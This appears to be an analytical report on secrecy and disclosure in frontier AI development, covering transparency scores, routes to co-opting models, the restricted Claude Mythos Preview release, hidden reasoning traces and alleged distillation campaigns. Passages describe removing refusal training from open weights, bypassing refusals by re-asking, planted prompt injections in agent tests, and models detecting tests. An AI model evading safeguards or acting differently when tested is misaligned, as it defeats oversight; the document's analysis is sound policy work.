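# Secrecy in frontier AI development: the risk of co-option and the public's claim to be heard

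## What can be hidden, from whom, and how much is hidden now

A frontier system is an AI system at or near the highest level of capability of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. A handful of companies build nearly all of them; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Hundreds of millions of people use their products every week, but outsiders know little about what goes into the systems, how the companies use them internally, or what the companies plan to build next.

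Companies keep quiet for several reasons, but the one that matters most here is fear of co-option, in which someone such as a spy, a rival firm, a government or an employee copies, seizes or redirects a system so that it serves someone other than the people meant to direct it. Defenders of secrecy argue that it protects everyone if details about a system would make co-option easier. Critics answer that people cannot judge or influence decisions they know nothing about, even when those decisions affect them, and that secrecy may itself help a few insiders take control. Both sides often argue about disclosure in general, but publishing the rules a company sets for its chatbot is very different from publishing the chatbot itself, and telling a regulator is different from telling the public.

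### What a developer can disclose

A developer holds at least these kinds of information, and can release or withhold each of them:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, and nobody can recall them once they are out.
- The code and the training method, which show others how to build something similar.
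- The training data. These show what the model had a chance to learn, whose writing and whose conversations went into it, and whether it had already seen the questions in its tests.
- Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They give some evidence of how it got there.
- Test results, which show what the model can do, at least on the tasks somebody thought to test.
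- The safety analysis: which dangers the developer looked for, what it found and what it did about them.
- The values the developer intends the model to have. An outsider who knows these can tell a malfunction from a design choice.
- Plans, including the conditions under which the developer would hold a model back.
- The existence of unreleased models, which shows how far the developer has moved beyond anything the public can use.

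A developer can be open in some ways and closed in others, and to different degrees, so it makes little sense to be for or against openness as such. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) made this point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI work at conferences, and the young OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Even those labs could have been far more open. Bostrom observed that a lab could install always-on microphones and webcams so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings.

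Bostrom separates technical information (the science, algorithms and source code) from information about capabilities, goals and plans. Technical information helps others build the system, while information about capabilities and plans helps a society see what is coming and prepare for it. Bostrom argues that this second benefit does not depend on detailed technical disclosure. He welcomes openness about safety techniques almost without reservation, and generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. He has mixed views on openness about capabilities, because it helps oversight but might intensify a race between developers. Openness about code and algorithms worries him most, especially late in the development of very advanced AI.

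All of this holds only as far as a developer can disclose one kind of information without revealing another, and that varies a lot. A company can publish its rules for a model's behaviour without revealing anything about how it trained the model. But a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon is both a safety analysis and a set of instructions.

### Who gets to see it

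A developer decides both what to disclose and to whom. The public includes users, voters and journalists. Independent researchers want to choose their own questions and publish the answers. Auditors check a company's claims against confidential material, usually under contract. Governments can act on what they learn, with laws or force, and rivals can copy it. A developer can disclose something to any one of these other audiences alone, but anything it tells the public also reaches the rest, along with any thieves.

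Transparency here means making information available to a stated audience, which can be, and often is, narrower than the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what 13 AI developers disclose, found that five give outside researchers credits for using their models. Google told the survey team that its release process may start with internal testing, move on to trusted outside testers, and only then reach a small part of its users. Developers can also send documents about their risk management to government bodies or industry groups without putting them online.

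Information disclosed to only a few people still leaks. Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns between labs among the important ways that ideas spread. This suggests that secrecy may work better against the public than against rivals, who can hire people who know. Choosing whom to tell is also a political decision. Bostrom notes that some technocrats would rather keep the conversation about advanced AI among scientific and political elites, and cite Europe's quarrels over genetically modified crops as a warning. Supporters of direct democracy reply that programmers, chief executives and officials may serve narrow interests of their own.

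### Secrecy, closed development and opacity

Secrecy means deliberately withholding information from some audience. Closed development is the narrower practice of building a system without publishing its weights, code or methods, though the company may let outsiders use the product. Opacity means that outsiders don't understand something, whether because of secrecy or for another reason.

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), an essay on machine-learning systems such as spam filters, Berkeley researcher Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity. The first is concealment, where a company hides how its system works to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people do not have. The third is complexity. A learned model weighs so many factors together, in ways so unlike human reasoning,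 that even the people who built it cannot follow how it reaches a result.

Even when a developer keeps nothing secret, people may be unable to find out why its model behaves as it does. A public consortium trained Apertus, the Swiss national model, on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), released the weights, the data and the training code. If Apertus gives someone in Zurich a misleading answer about pensions, the release is of almost no direct use in finding out why unless that person can program. A machine-learning engineer could search the training data for the source of the error or retrain the model without it, but would not find the reason written in the code. Training adjusted billions of weights until the model's outputs improved, and in the process the model formed internal patterns that no person chose. The *International AI Safety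 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, still describes the inner workings of such models as poorly understood.

The engineer could run those experiments only because the Swiss release included the weights and data. But engineers benefit first, and everyone else has to rely on what the engineers report.

### How much developers disclose now

The survey by Wan and colleagues, the third edition of a yearly index, is the fullest measurement of secrecy in the industry. Of its 100 yes-or-no questions, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, its tests and its release; and 36 concern the model's use and the company's policies. The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. The team compiled reports on another six from public sources,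 with an AI agent searching alongside the human researchers.

Two team members then independently scored each company on each question, and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could dispute the results, and those exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average. On some questions a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it, so the score measures candour about missing information as well as the information disclosed.

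The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average probably overstates how much frontier developers disclose. IBM, which raised the average, put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together averaged about a third of the available points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind a model. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

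Some of their counts, for the items most relevant here:

| Item | Developers disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Plans for future models or products | 9 |
| Security measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| The weights themselves | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Outside parties contracted to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
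| Evidence that safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

None of the 100 questions asks whether a company is running a stronger model that it has not released.

Developers publish the test results that help sell a model and withhold most of what would let anyone check them, which suggests that co-option is not their main fear. Wan and colleagues suggest other motives: copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, companies see computing power as a competitive edge, and reporting risks could expose them to liability. Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about environmental impact, though a figure for water use would probably not help a thief. Eight companies described how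 they guard their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other things. The researchers judged that disclosure at this level of detail reduces security little or not at all.

So fear of co-option explains at most part of the present secrecy. The risk of co-option could still justify some of that secrecy, even where a company has a worse reason for it. IBM's near-perfect score is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because a thief has less to gain from a model well behind the frontier.

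A developer can also release a model's weights and still score low on transparency. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, scored higher on average. But DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 with open weights, while Writer, which sells to businesses and keeps its flagship's weights private, scored 72. Mozilla's analysts looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

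It is harder to establish whether secrecy is growing. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions to score 14 developers and reported an average of 58, partly because companies now wrote their own reports and used them to publish new information. The 2025 results, announced under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, showed a 17-point drop in the average, but the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. The index team had kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter.

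Other changes are stronger evidence of a retreat than the average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and then stopped. Some real decline seems likely, though its size is unknown. The kinds of information companies hide have changed less. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers averaged 20% on data and 17% on computing power, compared with 62% on capabilities. The 2025 averages were 15% on the properties of the data, 26% on computing power and 40% on capabilities.

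The 2025 scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, which developers have since replaced. At least one of the gaps was still open in late 2026. That September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both spoke in favor of transparency. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, replied that companies could start immediately by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, which they already know.

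Bengio and colleagues point to gaps in knowledge that no scorecard of company disclosures would show. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. If outside testers find nothing wrong, that offers only limited reassurance, particularly when they had little time or access. Criminals are known to use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but systematic data on how often they do so and how badly it hurts people are also limited.

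Developers could close some of these gaps by giving testers more access or publishing the details that would let others repeat their tests. They could not publish a full explanation of how their models work inside, because they do not have one, and banks, the police and victims presumably hold much of the evidence about fraud. Developers also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable before a release, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate that decision.

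## How disclosure could let others take over a system

A co-opted system serves someone other than the people meant to direct it. Co-option differs from misuse in who controls the system. A fraudster who pays for a chatbot and talks it into writing phishing emails is misusing it, but the company can still notice, refuse the requests and close the account. If the same fraudster obtains the model's weights and runs it on rented computers, the fraudster has co-opted the model, and the company can do none of those things.

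Ordinary commercial copying, such as imitating a product's features or picking up a training trick, costs the developer money but doesn't give the rival control of anything. The distinction between copying and co-option is less clear when the rival ends up with a system about as powerful as the original. This is still competition if only the developer's shareholders lose, but it starts to look like co-option if the rival can now break into power stations, because everyone then has a reason to care. Developers have an incentive to present lost revenue as a public danger.

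The words "meant to direct it" are also open to dispute. Nobody thinks a thief has a right to a stolen model, but if a chief executive or a government takes personal charge of a model, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone took it from its proper owners.

### Six routes, and what each one needs

Stealing the weights is the most complete way to take over a system. An intruder, spy or bribed employee who copies the file gets the finished model without paying to train it and needs only enough hardware to run it. Disclosing where the company keeps the weights, who can reach them and what software protects them would help a thief far more than disclosing how the company trained the model.

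Someone who cannot steal the weights may be able to rebuild an equivalent model from published methods. This takes skilled staff, data and a great deal of computing power, so mainly companies and states could do it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that replicating a model typically requires access to nearly all of its components and development processes, so any one published detail helps less than it might seem to. Builders can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a method called distillation.

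If the developer has released the weights, the remaining obstacle is the model's safeguards, which are easy to remove. Monitoring, filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is part of the weights, but a user can remove it with further training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got past this by asking again. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that another Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working software attacks.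 The downloader in these cases has the developer's permission to run the model but redirects its purpose, so the word "co-option" is an awkward fit.

Attackers can also exploit published details of safeguards that are still in use. Someone who knows exactly how a filter works can look for wording that gets past it. This usually leads to misuse rather than co-option, because the developer still runs the model. But when the target is an AI agent working for somebody else, the attack can become co-option on a small scale. CAISI tests for this by planting hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent will read, and checking whether the agent follows them.

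A state can seize a system by law or force, and to do so it mostly needs to know that the system exists and is worth having. Insiders can also take over a system, and they already know most of what the company knows.

Nobody has measured how much each kind of disclosure helps each route. The ratings below are judgements based on what a taker would need.

| Disclosed item | Route it helps | How much |
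|---|---|---|
| Weights | Removing safeguards; makes theft unnecessary | Very much |
| Code and training method | Rebuilding | Much, for a taker with large computing power |
| Training data | Rebuilding | Much if the data themselves are available, little if only described |
| Reasoning traces | Rebuilding, by distillation | Possibly much |
| Security arrangements for the weights | Theft | Much for locations and access rights, little for general standards |
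| Exact workings of filters | Exploiting safeguards | Some, until the developer repairs the weakness |
| Safety analysis | Exploiting safeguards | Much if it includes working attacks, otherwise little |
| Test results, or the existence of an unreleased model | Theft and state seizure | Little: they supply a motive, but no means |
| Total computing power used | Rebuilding | Little: it indicates the budget |
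| Incident reports | Exploiting safeguards | Little once the developer has fixed the problem |
| Intended values | None in particular | Very little |
| Who may approve changes to the model | Theft, through bribery or blackmail | Little if the company names offices and not people |

Public disclosure tells insiders almost nothing they don't already know. It could even hinder them, because outsiders who know a model's intended values and the rules for changing it can more easily notice when someone breaks those rules. Fear of co-option is a serious reason to withhold perhaps a third of the items in the table, but a weak reason to withhold the rest.

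### The reasons developers have given

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, argued to his colleagues for secrecy. He was considering a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the results, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science".

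The email became public when OpenAI (2024) quoted it in a dispute with another co-founder, Elon Musk, who had replied "Yup" at the time. The body of OpenAI's post left out a bracketed remark, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) published the next day. In it, Sutskever adds that sharing everything is the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment. So even the early openness had a commercial purpose. The danger Sutskever described is only partly co-option. It starts with someone rebuilding a system from published science, but an unsafe AI in a hard takeoff might serve nobody, including its builder.

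OpenAI first publicly acted on such worries with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It published a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-weight model because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own replication in August. The delay gave others a few months to study the risk, but it is impossible to tell whether it prevented any harm.

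OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) went much further, giving no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which omissions each reason explained.

Anthropic's recent statements are mostly about misuse. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which explains why the company limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that hacking abilities like the model's will soon spread, potentially to actors who are not committed to deploying them safely. It adds that such abilities are another reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. This reason is also competitive, though the competitors are states.

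### Telling fear of co-option from fear of competition

A developer with no commercial rivals, but worried about thieves and hostile states, would still guard its weights, its access controls and any attack that currently defeats its filters. It would have little reason to hide the size of its training data. Commercial rivalry alone would lead a developer to hide the size of its data and its computing budget, because both would help a competitor plan.

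A developer has reason to hide its training method whether it fears competition or co-option. The method would save money for both a rival and a hostile state, and the developer may not be able to tell which of them is reading. This makes it hard to infer why the GPT-4 report leaves out the details it does. Fear of co-option could plausibly explain why it omits the architecture and training method, but is a poor explanation for omitting total computing power. Competition explains all three omissions.

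A model's age also helps show whether the risk of co-option can explain a developer's secrecy, because that reason no longer applies once anyone can download a more capable model. On the research group Epoch AI's scale of general capability, the original GPT-4 scores 126, while Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 152. Someone who reconstructed GPT-4 now would gain very little power, so any developer that still withholds the details of a model that old needs some other reason.

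Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview shows how unevenly developers disclose. Its more than 240 pages cover hacking tests, biological weapons trials and an assessment by a psychiatrist. The section on training data describes a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. A somewhat fuller description, listing the categories of data and their rough shares, would probably be more useful to copyright lawyers and rival firms than to a thief.

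### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case for withholding an item because of co-option needs all of these:

1. The system gives whoever holds it great power.
2. Disclosing the item would materially lower the cost of taking the system.
3. The taker would use the system worse than the developer does.
4. Secrecy would hold long enough to matter.
5. No narrower restriction would do.

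The five premises must all be true of the same item and the same taker. Someone who is 80% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident in the whole argument (0.8^5). A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe justifies a lot of secrecy about the weights of a very dangerous model. That reply is much weaker for an item such as the size of a dataset, because the chance that disclosing it would materially help a taker is far below 80%.

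The premise about power has become easier to accept as models have improved. Whether whoever took over a system would be worse than its developer depends on both parties, and critics object to letting the developer judge. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski grants that the dangers are real and many people leading the labs are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". The other three premises are easier to test against evidence.

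### Does disclosure make taking the system much easier?

Security experts have argued for well over a century about whether disclosing how a system works makes it easier to attack. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs included among his principles for military ciphers that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the working assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under that assumption, only the key must stay secret, and it is short and easy to replace.

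*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a study of what AI developers could learn from this history, concedes that hiding the design of a well-built system can help, because an attacker must first find out how it works. But a company that relies on secrecy may have a false sense of security, since flaws exist whether or not anyone has published them. Openness lets more people look for flaws, though the study cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that this works only if people examine the code and developers repair it promptly.

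Kerckhoffs's principle applies well to the systems that guard a model. A company should protect its weights in a way that works even if intruders know how it stores them. It can then describe its security in general terms with little added risk.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not support publishing a model's weights. The developer must keep them secret, like a key, but a company whose key leaks can issue a new one and make the old one worthless, while a stolen model keeps working. Kerckhoffs was also concerned with people breaking a system, whereas a frontier developer has to worry about people copying it as well. A full description of a good cipher does not let anyone read messages without the key, but a full description of a good training method lets anyone with enough computers build the kind of model the developer was trying to protect.

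Publishing flaws becomes riskier as models improve. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay for repairs. This leaves a short gap between a repair becoming visible and users installing it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with Firefox browser repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This supports keeping a flaw secret until its repair has been distributed, which is a much more modest demand than keeping secret how a system works.

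### How long does secrecy hold?

Weights have leaked before. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the French company's models. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, which suggests that weights are hard to contain once shared, even with a trusted group. The leaks are only limited evidence of how well a company can guard weights that never leave its control.

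Secrecy can also fail without a leak, when others build something as good. The gap between closed models and the best open-weight models measures how long this takes, though estimates depend on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the best open-weight model's score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for Epoch AI using only hacking skills. The two government institutes compared particular models on their own tests.

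| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best US model) |

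The AISI range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them.

All these figures probably understate the lag somewhat. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open-weight models may also score higher on public tests than their abilities warrant. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

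Still, keeping methods secret can delay open-weight developers by roughly the length of the lag at most, since publishing every method could do no more than eliminate it. The delay from secrecy is presumably shorter, because those developers also have to find the computing power. A stolen model also loses much of its value within months. Judging by CAISI's results, someone who stole Claude Opus 4.6 in July 2026 would have gained roughly the hacking ability that anyone could get by downloading GLM-5.2 for free, though stealing the newest model would have gained them much more.

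AISI describes the lag of a few months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before others get similar abilities without safeguards. That may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is probably not long enough to replace a water company's old control software. The delay protects much less where nobody is using it to prepare.

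### Would a narrower restriction do?

Some restrictions are temporary, such as coordinated disclosure and GPT-2's staged release. Others limit who gets the details. For example, a developer can describe a working attack to a government institute and tell the public only that the attack exists.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release of model weights. A developer would release a model's weights openly only after a rigorous risk assessment and credible evidence that it can contain the dangers. It would restrict access or withhold the weights where there is a credible threat of misuse. Researchers could still get access to more capable models under suitable conditions. AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require access to weights.

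Tiers work less well for weights than for most information, because a developer can make a model more open but can never reverse that. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. They also observe that, without common standards, one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A cautious developer's tiers therefore delay the danger only until a less cautious developer catches up. The fifth premise seems right for the weights of the most dangerous models, and keeping those weights closed is the only restriction likely to work. A delay or a smaller audience would be enough for nearly everything else in the table of disclosed items.

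### A hard example: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The company gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AISI confirmed a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

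The danger Anthropic described was overwhelmingly misuse. It said a wider release would require better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Those safeguards address misuse by customers, but someone who stole the weights would not be subject to them.

The restriction did little to prevent co-option. Anthropic had never planned to publish the weights, so the restriction didn't take away anyone's chance to strip safeguards from them. Having fewer customers did help, because fewer people could collect outputs for distillation or probe the filters. But limiting the customer list does not in itself stop a spy from copying the weights, and the announcement alerted intelligence services that they were worth copying. The restriction also didn't constrain insiders. According to Anthropic, an early version had been available inside the company since February 24, six weeks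 before the public heard of it. Nothing prevented other developers from building their own equivalent.

Unauthorised users also got around the restriction. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating. As Kerckhoffs's principle implies, a location that outsiders can guess offers little protection. The group could use the model but did not get its weights, so this was unauthorised access and stopped short of co-option.

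Sceptics questioned whether the restriction was needed. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The comparison slightly overstates their case. With the developers' outer safeguards switched off, CAISI found GPT-5.5 slightly better at hacking puzzles (71% against 66%) but clearly worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack (41% against 57%). The public version of GPT-5.5 also had its safeguards on, so its uneventful launch is weak evidence of what would happen if such a model were released without them.

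The delay did have some benefit. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It reported that the bottleneck was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so the number found overstates how much safer anyone had become. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. For general ability, that estimate was if anything cautious, since Raschka's figures show two open-weight models at or above the level of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's first public model of the Mythos class, by December 1. The figures do not establish whether either model is as good at hacking.

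The case also shows how quickly a developer's view of what is necessary can change. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved very suddenly or the company had lowered its standard.

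Throughout, Anthropic restricted access to the model much more than information about it. It published the long system card, named its main partners and gave technical details of some repaired flaws. For many of the other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are released, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had them in April. In October Anthropic replaced the closed list with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

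## Why companies hide their models' reasoning

A model asked whether a deposit covers six weeks' rent might write out a sum that mixes up weekly and monthly rent, then correct it before answering. It writes this reasoning trace the same way it writes the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so writing out the steps improves the result. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. Its successor o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, solved 74%.

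The developer can show users the full trace, a summary written by a model, or nothing. A full trace can help a user find a mistake but can also help a rival train a competing model.

### OpenAI hid its traces and DeepSeek published them

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave several reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning traces. The company wanted to be able to monitor the traces, for example for signs that the model was manipulating its user. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the traces to follow company policy or to please users. But it did not want to show users an "unaligned" trace, one without that training. It also listed user experience and competitive advantage as reasons, without elaborating on either. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.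 To partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answers, and it showed users a summary of the traces.

The listed reasons do not include the fear that someone dangerous would copy the model, unless "competitive advantage" covers it. Not all paying customers were persuaded. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that OpenAI billed developers for reasoning tokens they could not see.

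In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did the opposite with R1, a reasoning model of similar ability. It released the weights, showed users the whole trace, and licensed the model so that anyone could train other models on its outputs.

The leading American developers have since moved towards OpenAI's position. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning in early 2025, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic now tells developers that the text they see is never the raw trace, and on many models they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. They pay the same whether or not they ask. Anthropic says in one guide that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", but does not describe the misuse. Google also withdrew detailed traces from AI Studio, its tool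 for developers, and one developer started a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*.

OpenAI still offers summaries of its hosted models' reasoning, though users have complained that these often arrive empty. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and adds that the hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Anyone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer can read everything it writes, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its reasoning.

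### How a rival learns from a trace

To distil an existing model (the teacher) into a new one (the student), a developer first collects prompts on whatever the student should learn, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. Then it shows the student each prompt and the teacher's reply so far, and checks how much probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's reply, the developer adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

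loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the student's probability for a token, given everything before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's tokens a low probability. The developer needs only the teacher's text, not its weights.

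If a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the reply is only "408", the student model can lower its loss by memorising that answer, which doesn't help with 18 × 23. A trace would include 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then the sum. The student may already be nearly able to do each step, and the steps are useful in other multiplications. On a hard problem, the answer might be three digits long and the trace thousands of tokens, including failed attempts and the checks that exposed them. A summary of the trace leaves out most of these steps, failed attempts and checks.

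DeepSeek tested distillation by training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. One, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47.0%. The experiment did not compare full traces with bare answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traces, but it does show why a rival would want them. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* adds that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop and that distillation offers a shortcut.

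### The alleged campaigns

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic made the most detailed accusation a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

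| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

The DeepSeek figure is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own small models. A campaign of that size could improve a particular skill, but it could not account for most of a frontier system. MiniMax's alleged campaign was much larger, at 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

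In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, in a letter that Reuters saw. On September 8 three US security agencies said six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The six were StepFun, Z.ai and the four already named. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, however, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

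Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry did respond to the US agencies, calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already countered in July by accusing US firms of training their models on Chinese data.

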